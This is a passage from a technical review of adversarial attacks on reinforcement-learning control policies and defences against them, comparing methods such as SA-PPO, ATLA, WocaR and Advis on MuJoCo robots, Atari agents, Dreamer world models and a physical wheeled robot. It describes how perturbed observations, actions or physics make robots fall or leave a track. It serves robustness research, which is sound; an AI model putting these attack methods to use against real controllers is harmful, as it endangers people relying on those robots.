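Zhang and colleagues also gave the policy a memory by using an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Against a fixed adversary, the policy faces a partially observable task, in which earlier observations and actions help it infer the true state. Their most robust policies combined ATLA, the LSTM and the SA-PPO penalty. An LSTM with ordinary training did not reliably help. In HalfCheetah, its lowest return was −886, compared with −660 for the network without memory.

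### Estimating the worst case from ordinary episodes

WocaR-PPO replaces the adversary with a second critic, $\underline{Q}$, which estimates the return under continued attack. Andam and colleagues give its training target as

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat{a}),$$

where $A(s')$ contains the actions that an attacker could induce in the next state $s'$. Convex relaxation supplies this set, and a 50-step gradient search finds the minimum. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value. WocaR-PPO also includes the SA-PPO penalty, with more weight in states where a bad action would be costly. However, Andam and colleagues found that the published code leaves out these weights.

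Nakanishi and colleagues developed a method for SAC, which reuses old data and therefore needs fewer simulation steps. They prove that the adversary's value is the negative of the policy's value under the same attack, so the policy's own critic can guide the adversary. They also soften the adversary. With one choice of softening, it picks false observations with probability

$$\nu(\hat{s} \mid s) \propto \exp\big(-V(s, \hat{s})/\alpha\big)$$

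within the box, where $V(s,\hat{s})$ is the value, in the true state, of acting on the false observation. If two false observations have values of 100 and 90 and $\alpha$ is 10, the adversary picks the more harmful one 73% of the time. A smaller $\alpha$ brings it closer to a strict worst case. One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate this distribution, while VALT-EPS mixes random noise with observations from a gradient search. Both used one million steps in HalfCheetah, compared with ten million for ATLA.

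Adversarial importance sampling (Advis), which Andam and colleagues published in September 2026, uses ordinary training episodes to estimate a policy's return under attack, without an adversary or a second critic. For each recorded action that turned out better than average, it uses the lowest probability under attack that the bounds from convex relaxation allow, and for a worse one, the highest. It divides this probability by the original one, then multiplies the ratios over the time steps to give each episode a weight. Suppose two episodes have returns of 100 and 20 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6. Their ordinary average is 60, but the estimate under attack is 36. Training then reduces the gap between these figures or raises the lower one.

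Products of many ratios can explode or shrink to zero. Advis limits this by using short stretches of each episode and increasing epsilon gradually.

### Adapting the strength to each state

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adapts the strength of training perturbations to how fragile the robot is in each state. A critic predicts the return from the state and the length of the perturbation. The method tries 40 lengths and picks the largest one that keeps the predicted return at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the worst-case return to the clean return. If these returns are 1,000 and 5,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the predicted return must be at least 3,400. The method then draws training perturbations at random, mostly shorter than the chosen length.

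In HalfCheetah, SAC policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength resisted attacks of about that strength, but not ones that were much weaker or stronger. Choosing the strength at random during training protected policies against a wider range of attacks, and adapting it with an $\alpha$ of 0.6 gave higher returns at every strength tested, including zero. The main results come from tests with the same one-step gradient attack used in training, so they are weak evidence that the policies would resist a learned adversary.

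### Four kinds of PPO policy compared

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with three of these defences. They trained every policy for two million steps and attacked it with random noise, a multi-step attack on $V$, MAD and PA-AD. The table shows the lowest mean return across the four attacks at an epsilon of 0.15.

| Robot | Training | Clean return, undiscounted | Clean return, discounted | Attacked return, discounted | Discounted loss |
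|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,275.1 | 421.5 | 100.3 | 76% |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 4,320.3 | 349.4 | 339.7 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA-PPO | 4,267.1 | 345.7 | 173.8 | 50% |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-PPO | 3,952.2 | 331.4 | 300.9 | 9% |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,471.7 | 269.2 | 100.3 | 63% |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,203.0 | 256.4 | 255.8 | 0.2% |
| Hopper | ATLA-PPO | 3,227.5 | 257.5 | 154.5 | 40% |
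| Hopper | WocaR-PPO | 3,358.3 | 267.9 | 242.2 | 10% |
| Walker2D | PPO | 3,887.0 | 278.5 | 116.2 | 58% |
| Walker2D | SA-PPO | 3,858.3 | 298.3 | 248.0 | 17% |
| Walker2D | ATLA-PPO | 3,647.7 | 276.7 | 111.6 | 60% |
| Walker2D | WocaR-PPO | 4,271.3 | 287.9 | 152.7 | 47% |

In HalfCheetah, the defended policies had undiscounted clean returns 18% to 25% lower than ordinary PPO's. SA-PPO's discounted return there was 72 points lower than PPO's without an attack and 239 points higher under the worst attack, so SA-PPO has the higher average return if more than about 23% of episodes are under that attack. In Hopper, the defended policies' clean returns were 3% to 8% lower. In Walker2D, WocaR-PPO had a higher clean return than ordinary PPO.

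An epsilon of 0.15 is three times the usual strength for Walker2D. At the usual 0.05, SA-PPO lost 0.3% of its discounted return and WocaR-PPO lost 1%, while ATLA-PPO and ordinary PPO each lost 18%.

ATLA-PPO may have done poorly partly because of the experimental setup. Chen and colleagues used the same small network without memory for every method, while Zhang and colleagues got their best ATLA results with an LSTM and the SA-PPO penalty. Two million steps may also be too few for ATLA's alternating training.

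SA-PPO's 0.2% loss in Hopper probably understates the damage because it is measured in discounted return. Chen and colleagues report undiscounted returns under attack only for their own method, which sets a separate perturbation limit for each observation entry and state. With these limits and a tolerated loss of 20, PA-AD reduced SA-PPO's discounted return in Hopper by 3% and its undiscounted return by 44%, from 3,203.0 to 1,802.7.

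### Passing a gradient test and failing a stronger one

These comparisons do not include plain FGSM. The most similar attacks follow a critic's gradient for several steps, and defended policies often withstand them easily. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trained 17 policies per method and reported results for the median policy. The table combines some of these results with those of two other teams. All returns are undiscounted and measured at the usual attack strengths.

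| Source | Policy | No attack | Gradient attack on a critic | Strongest learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SA-PPO, Hopper | 3,705 | 3,789 | 1,076 |
| Li and colleagues | SA-PPO, Walker2D | 4,875 | 5,029 | 997 |
| Li and colleagues | WocaR-PPO, HalfCheetah | 4,723 | 4,846 | 2,270 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | SA-PPO, Walker2D | 4,323 | 4,162 | 281 |

A tester who ran only the gradient attack would conclude that all four policies were almost immune. FGSM on the same loss would probably be just as misleading, because a lower $V$ does not necessarily mean a worse action. Training against perturbations may also make each torque error too small to matter by itself, but a learned adversary can still cause a fall by combining many small errors.

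A better loss makes a gradient test more informative. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked their SAC policies by lowering $Q$ instead. This multi-step attack reduced the return of VALT-EPS in HalfCheetah to 4,647, lower than any of the four learned adversaries did. An FGSM test of a defended policy should therefore at least use a $Q$ critic.

### What to run before believing a defence

A tester should start with undefended policies that have the same network size and number of training steps as the defended policy. Random noise, FGSM through a $Q$ critic, PGD and MAD take little compute and can quickly expose a failed defence. If these attacks don't substantially reduce the defended policy's return, the tester should train Robust Sarsa critics, learned adversaries and PA-AD attackers against that policy.

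Attack settings do not carry over well from one defence to another. Andam and colleagues ran 432 configurations of the PA-AD attack against six defences and identified the most harmful 5% for each. These sets overlapped little, so an attack tuned on SA-PPO may make another defence look robust only because the attack's settings are wrong for that defence.

Their full test used 2,328 attackers per policy: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 learned adversaries and 432 with Robust Sarsa. Attacking all six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot. A smaller search may be enough for many purposes. In a trial with Robust Sarsa on one defence, 56 randomly chosen configurations came close to the strongest attack in the full grid, though none beat it.

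How much return a policy loses also depends on the algorithm used to train the adversary. In Walker2D, the SA-PPO policy that Nakanishi and colleagues tested had a return of 4,101 against an adversary trained with PPO, but only 293 against one trained with SAC.

The tester should also try epsilons larger than the one used in training. In Hopper, the WocaR-PPO policies of Chen and colleagues lost 10% of their discounted return at an epsilon of 0.15 and 57% at 0.20. The attack on $V$ did not reduce it even at 0.20.

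Averages over attackers can hide the most important failures. In one comparison, Andam and colleagues found that the policy with the best mean and median return collapsed under some attacks. They recommend reporting the lowest return and the average return under the most damaging few percent of attackers.

Published results for the same defence vary widely. For SA-PPO in Walker2D at an epsilon of 0.05, the lowest return was 2,908 in tests by Zhang and colleagues, 997 in those by Li and colleagues, 401 in those by Andam and colleagues, and 281 in those by Nakanishi and colleagues. The teams trained different policies as well as different attackers, so the published return for a method is a poor guide to how another policy trained with it will perform under attack.

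### Whether robustness must cost clean return

Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that if policies see only the current observation, there may be no single policy that does best against its strongest adversary from every starting state. This finding began the theoretical dispute and suggested a conflict between robustness and clean return. Li and colleagues build on a later framework that allows only perturbations that don't change the optimal action. Under that restriction, the policy with the best clean return is also the best under attack.

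The argument depends heavily on the restriction. A robot's best torques probably change slightly with almost any change in posture, so an ordinary epsilon box likely contains observations that the framework excludes. The result shows that a conflict is not inevitable in principle, but it does not guarantee that one policy can be best at both in Hopper with an epsilon of 0.075.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of clean return seen in practice to the training process. Compared with ordinary PPO, training against the strongest adversary they could approximate reduced the clean return by 32% in Hopper, 56% in Walker2D and 72% in HalfCheetah. They argue that a policy moving from a slow, robust gait to a fast, robust one often passes through fast but fragile gaits. Under the strongest adversary, fragile gaits receive very low returns, so the gradient leads back to the slow gait. In an example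 with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

The BAR-PPO defence trains against a weaker adversary that maximises the change in the action distribution, and mixes in ordinary training. The table compares it with other methods, giving the clean return first and then the lowest return under attack. RADIAL, another defence based on convex relaxation, minimises an upper bound on the PPO loss under attack.

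| Source | Training | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PPO | 3,081 → 79 | 4,662 → 336 | 5,048 → −213 |
| Li and colleagues | strongest adversary | 2,101 → 1,001 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 1,412 → 1,079 |
| Li and colleagues | BAR-PPO | 3,684 → 1,340 | 4,732 → 2,699 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Andam and colleagues | SA-PPO penalty | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 | 4,903 → 3,796 |
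| Andam and colleagues | RADIAL | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 | 4,054 → 4,028 |
| Andam and colleagues | WocaR | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 | 5,666 → −89 |
| Andam and colleagues | Advis | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 | 4,781 → 4,111 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 6,157 → 4,806 |
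| Nakanishi and colleagues | SAC | 3,199 → 2,979 | 5,866 → 337 | 10,985 → −51 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | VALT-EPS | 3,297 → 3,212 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 6,027 → 4,647 |

BAR-PPO's results support the view that much of the loss in clean return comes from training. BAR-PPO achieved higher clean and attacked returns than training against the strongest adversary in all three tasks, and its clean return matched or exceeded ordinary PPO's in Hopper and Walker2D.

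Advis had the highest worst-case return of the six methods that Andam and colleagues tested on each robot, but its clean return was 27% below that of the SA-PPO penalty in Hopper and 28% below WocaR's in Walker2D. Giving up clean return is not enough to make a policy robust, however. RADIAL had the lowest clean return in Walker2D, and its return still collapsed under attack. WocaR may have scored low in these tests because each method was tested without the SA-PPO penalty, which other teams include.

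The apparent loss of clean return also depends on how good the undefended policy is. BAR-PPO's clean return in HalfCheetah is only 4% below that of Li and colleagues' own PPO policy, but 32% below that of Zhang and colleagues' PPO policy. VALT-EPS loses no clean return in Hopper or Walker2D, but in HalfCheetah its clean return is 45% below that of a SAC policy trained for the same number of steps. HalfCheetah's reward keeps rising with speed, and the fastest gaits may depend on sharp reactions to small changes in observation, which robust training suppresses. On current evidence, robustness need not reduce clean returns much in Hopper or Walker2D, but no method in these comparisons achieves both robustness and the highest clean returns in HalfCheetah.

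## Comparing with image-based agents, other tasks and other kinds of attack

In Atari games, FGSM can eliminate an agent's entire score with image changes too small to see. Published attacks on locomotion policies usually need a larger epsilon, but the values aren't directly comparable because epsilon measures changes to pixels in Atari and changes to joint readings in locomotion.

### The first Atari experiments

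Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN and two policy-based algorithms, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starts and kept at most three that scored within 80% of the best. Each result is an average over ten episodes.

The DQN agents always take the action with the highest $Q$ value, and using that choice as the label gives a zero gradient for almost every input. To compute the attack, the team therefore converted the $Q$ values into probabilities with a softmax function. The agents still chose the action with the highest value.

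The team also compared three ways of limiting the perturbation, scaled so that a single epsilon determines all three limits. Each observation consists of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

| Limit on | Budget at an epsilon of 0.001 | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| each entry ($L_\infty$) | 0.001 per entry | shifts every entry slightly, as in ordinary FGSM |
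| Euclidean length ($L_2$) | 0.168 | follows the gradient itself |
| total change ($L_1$) | 28.2 | changes about 28 influential entries as far as possible |

With ordinary FGSM, an epsilon of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. All three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN most of all. The $L_1$ attack did the most damage at a given epsilon. In Pong, this attack added a fake ball below the real one.

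A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the perturbed frame in that format would erase the change. To use an epsilon this small, the attacker has to alter the scaled numbers inside the agent's software rather than the picture on the screen.

The $L_1$ result could also be tested in locomotion. In Hopper, an epsilon of 0.075 across 11 entries allows a total change of 0.825, which an attacker could instead apply to a single entry. The Hopper policy that Chen, Liu and Katz tested lost 88% of its return when one entry had a constant error of 0.4, so attacking a few entries may do more harm than FGSM in locomotion too.

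### Losing the whole score at an epsilon of 0.01

Huang and colleagues did not compare FGSM with random noise. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* adds this control in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, with agents trained by DQN, PPO and A2C, a close relative of A3C. Random noise had little effect. FGSM was the most effective attack, and at an epsilon of 0.01 it destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway.

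The DQN agent's score fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 21 to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, which means it lost every point. The paper calls this kind of fall a 100% drop, but the percentage formula used for locomotion returns would give 200% for Pong.

FGSM also has an advantage in Atari because it can alter frames that the agent has already stored. At each step, it perturbs all four frames afresh, including the earlier ones. A standard Hopper or Walker2D observation covers a single moment, so it contains no earlier frames to alter.

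In the same paper, FGSM needed an epsilon of about 0.2 to seriously reduce returns in Walker2D, 20 times the value that destroyed the Atari agents' performance. The Atari attack lowered the score of the agent's chosen action, while the Walker2D attack used the less reliable $V$ loss, so this ratio does not measure how much more robust locomotion policies are.

### Input size, actions and units

Input size, the type of action and the units of epsilon could each help explain why image-based agents fail at smaller epsilons. None of the experiments below varies only one of these three factors, so the evidence for each is indirect.

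#### Number of inputs

Random noise barely affected Atari agents whose performance FGSM destroyed, but in the 2021 tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, noise alone cut returns in Hopper and Walker2D by about a third. This difference is consistent with the square-root bound, under which FGSM's advantage over random signs can be far larger with Atari's 28,224 inputs than with Hopper's 11 or Walker2D's 17.

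*Adversarial Policies* (2019) also found that policies for Humanoid robots were much easier to attack than policies for Ant robots, which have fewer dimensions. However, its attacker controls an opposing robot and can influence the victim only through that robot's behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of perturbing sensors.

The effect of input size on FGSM is therefore still an inference. A direct test would be to train policies for the same robot on joint readings and on images of different resolutions, then compare how much FGSM and noise reduce each policy's returns.

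#### Discrete and continuous actions

An Atari agent chooses from a short list of actions, so a tiny perturbation can switch it from "up" to "down" if the two have nearly equal scores, whereas a continuous policy's torque changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. If this difference explained the gap, image-based agents with continuous actions should be much more robust to attack than Atari agents.

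In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained SAC policies on images of MuJoCo robots and attacked them with an epsilon of 8/255, or about 0.031. The table gives mean returns over ten random seeds under two multi-step attacks, PGD and MAD.

| Task | No attack | PGD | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859.3 | 150.7 | 29.0 |
| Walker Walk | 944.3 | 342.8 | 149.6 |
| Walker Run | 718.2 | 118.4 | 38.6 |
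| Hopper Stand | 849.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

PGD reduced the return by between 64% and almost 100%, so continuous actions alone do not protect an image-based agent. These percentages are not directly comparable with the Hopper and Walker2D results, because the image-based tasks use different rewards from Gymnasium's, their scores range from 0 to 1,000, and their episodes continue after a fall.

RoAd-RL's DQN agent in LunarLander has discrete actions but only eight observation entries, and it kept about 79% of its return under FGSM, averaged over strengths up to 0.05. This also counts against the type of action as the explanation. The number of inputs, or something correlated with it, is a better candidate, although the two experiments also differ in algorithm, task and units.

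*SEBA* also includes Atari agents, but its results for them are a poor basis for comparing action types. MAD lowered the score in Pong only from 21 to 15. If the epsilon was again 8/255, this is hard to reconcile with the real-time study, where FGSM at a third of that epsilon reduced another agent's score to −21.

#### Pixel range and standard deviations

For pixels, an epsilon of 0.01 is 1% of the range from black to white, whereas for Hopper an epsilon of 0.075 usually means 0.075 standard deviations. Which perturbation is larger therefore depends on how they are measured.

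Much of the screen in Pong hardly ever changes, so many pixels have a standard deviation close to zero. Even for a pixel that varies more, with a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.05, a change of 0.01 is 0.2 standard deviations, nearly three times Hopper's 0.075. The Atari attack is therefore larger when measured in standard deviations.

Dividing each perturbation by the range of the value it changes can reverse which one is larger. In Hopper, a normalised epsilon of 0.075 shifts the apparent torso angle by up to about 0.015 radians, which is almost 4% of the 0.4-radian range in which an episode can continue, compared with 1% for pixels.

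These comparisons come from arithmetic, not experiments. A tester could check whether units explain part of the gap by attacking an image-based agent with perturbations scaled to each pixel's standard deviation and measuring how many standard deviations it takes to halve the return.

### World models that control robots from images

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family. These agents learn a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short internal state, carries this state forward as memory and predicts how it will change. The policy and the critic take this state as input instead of the image.

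The benchmark covers ten robot-arm tasks and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including Hopper Stand and three walker tasks. Each result is an average over 20 runs. The robustness score for the Control Suite tasks is the average return over the tested range of epsilons, divided by 1,000.

On the ten control tasks, the most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, had a mean return of 929 without an attack, so an attack with no effect would give a score of about 0.93. The score was 0.82 under random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the gradient attacks. As in Atari, most of the damage came from the direction of the perturbation. The gradient-attack scores average the results for FGSM and ten-step PGD, so they do not show the effect of FGSM alone.

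#### Which loss did the most damage

The team used five losses. Two target the policy, one by moving its action distribution away from the original and the other by making that distribution more random. Of the other three, one lowers the critic's value estimate, one moves the internal state away from the original, and one makes the state differ from the model's own prediction.

Lowering the value was the strongest attack in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Making the policy more random was strongest in 28, moving the action distribution in 12, and each of the remaining losses in four.

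The success of the value loss is surprising, because attacks on $V$ did little against Zhang and colleagues' PPO policy in Walker2D. The reason may be that a Dreamer agent's policy and critic share the same internal state. The attack has to change that state to lower the value, which also changes what the policy acts on. A PPO policy with a separate critic lacks this link. The *ARB4WM* paper suggests instead that low value estimates may steer the agent away from useful actions, but this is less likely because a Dreamer agent uses its critic to train the policy, not to choose actions afterwards.

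The ranking may also underrate the two losses that measure distance from the original action distribution and from the original internal state. The benchmark's algorithm starts at the true image with no random offset, so the gradients of both losses start at zero. Randomness inside the agent may make the computed gradients nonzero, but their direction could then be partly noise. Adding a random start would show whether these losses are really weaker.

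#### Attacking some of the frames

The team also attacked only part of each episode. The table shows R2-Dreamer's scores on four control tasks under attacks that use the value loss, with epsilons up to 0.12.

| Frames attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| all | 0.442 |
| first half of the episode | 0.678 |
| second half of the episode | 0.737 |
| every second frame | 0.678 |
| every fourth frame | 0.890 |
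| every sixth frame | 0.940 |

Attacking every sixth frame did less harm than adding random noise to every frame, which gave 0.912. The agent apparently recovers if it receives enough unperturbed images between attacks.

Attacking the first half of the episode did more harm than attacking the second. The team thinks this is because early errors stay in the agent's memory. But a robot that falls early may also still be on the ground when the attack stops, which would lower its later reward even if its memory were accurate. Clearing the memory halfway through the episode would separate the two effects. If a policy has no memory, an early attack can affect later reward only through the robot's physical state.

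### A wheeled robot on an indoor track

Observation attacks can also work on physical robots. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a small wheeled robot leave its track in 17 of 19 test segments. The robot stayed on the track in all five segments with random noise of the same size and in all 20 segments without an attack.

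There were only five noise segments, but if noise and the attack were equally harmful, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 2,000 tries. The result does not predict what FGSM would do to a walking robot, because the attack takes many steps and the perturbed input consists of an encoded camera image and the robot's speed and turning rate, not joint readings.

### Changing the actions or the physics

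An attacker can also target the policy's actions or the environment's dynamics instead of the observations. In an action attack, the policy receives the true observation and chooses its usual torques, but the attacker alters them before they reach the joints. In a dynamics attack, the attacker changes how the robot's body or surroundings respond, without altering the observations or the torques.

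Xiao and colleagues tried both on their DDPG policies in Hopper and HalfCheetah. For the action attack, they trained a second network to minimise the policy's return. They report that the attack was effective and grew stronger with a larger limit, but they show the results only in plots, without giving numbers in the text.

It is unclear exactly what this attack changed in the two robots. The paper defines the perturbation as an addition to the $Q$ values, which would change a DQN agent's choices, but a DDPG policy does not use $Q$ when it acts.

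In the dynamics attack, the team changed the masses and rotational inertias of the body parts by up to 10% to put the robot in a particular state at a particular time, such as having the Hopper turned over. One version tried random changes. The other used an attacker trained with DDPG to choose them, with more reward the closer the robot came to the target state. The table gives the remaining distance to that state, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

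| Robot | Random search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 |

In Hopper, the trained attacker reached the target almost exactly, although it could change each property by at most 10%. In HalfCheetah, it came only 27% closer than random search. The two robots had different targets, so this does not prove that HalfCheetah is harder to steer.

These distances cannot be compared with the return that the same policies lost under FGSM. A robot could fall while still far from the target state, or come close to that state and lose little reward. To compare the three kinds of attack, a tester would have to record the return under each. Even then, no epsilon is equivalent to a 10% change in mass, so the comparison would rank attacks at particular strengths rather than kinds of attack.

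Xiao and colleagues regard changes to the physics as the more realistic threat, because the attacker does not need access to the robot's software.

### Why robustness may not carry over

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that changing observations and changing dynamics affect an agent in structurally different ways. A simplified robot shows why a defence against one can make the other worse. Let $x_t$ be its lean, and let the policy push back with a torque equal to $k$ times the lean it observes:

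$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t - k(x_t + e) + d.$$

Here $e$ is a constant sensor error and $d$ is a constant error in the torque. The lean settles at

$$x = \frac{d - ke}{0.1 + k}.$$

The last column of the table replaces the factor 0.9 with 1.15, which describes a body that tips over by itself.

| Policy | Final lean, sensor error of 0.1 | Final lean, torque error of 0.1 | Changed physics, no other error |
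|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response, $k = 0.5$ | 0.08 | 0.17 | lean shrinks by 35% per step |
| Weak response, $k = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | lean grows by 5% per step |

The weak response reduces the effect of a false sensor reading, but for the same reason it corrects real errors poorly. The robot's final lean under a torque error is three times as large, and the robot falls under the changed physics. SA-PPO's penalty could have this side effect if it makes the policy respond too weakly.

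Robustness to torque errors can carry over to false observations, because a false observation harms the robot only by making the policy choose different torques. If a robot keeps its return under every possible torque error of up to 0.25, it also keeps it under any false observation that shifts the torque by no more than 0.25. Robustness to false observations does not guarantee robustness to torque errors. A policy may seem robust to false observations only because they hardly change its torques, in which case it has not been trained to recover from wrong torques.

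Benchmarks therefore need to test each kind of disturbance separately, as *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) does. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent comparison, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. ATLA, which trains policies against false observations, did best under both observation and action disturbances when combined with a memory and the SA-PPO penalty. It may have done well under action disturbances because its adversary makes the policy choose wrong torques during training, so the policy has to learn to recover from them.

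SAC with domain randomisation, which varies the robot's physical properties between training episodes, did best under changed physics and delayed actions. Part of its lead may come from SAC itself, since the ATLA policies used PPO. The ranking also depends on the task and the disturbances.

*RobustRLlib* also tested the ATLA policy in Hopper under changed physics, actuator errors, external forces and delays. Changed physics lowered the score the most, and delayed actions alone reduced it by about two-thirds. With the disturbances combined, the policy kept less than half of its normal score. A policy that passes an FGSM test can therefore still fail when its actions are delayed.

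Training on the kind of disturbance a policy will face does not guarantee robustness either. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) studied MuJoCo walking policies trained on a fixed dataset. These policies were more vulnerable to action errors than policies trained by trial and error, and adding action errors to the dataset did not significantly improve their robustness.

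Robustness to one attack may not carry over to another attack on the same observations. The real-time study tested Visual Foresight, a defence that predicts each Atari frame from earlier ones and uses the prediction to detect an attack and choose a replacement action. In Pong, at an epsilon of 0.01, the defended DQN agent kept its full score of 21 under FGSM but scored −19.7 under a perturbation computed once per episode and then left unchanged. The unchanged perturbation also appears in the earlier frames that the defence uses, so its predictions may have included it.
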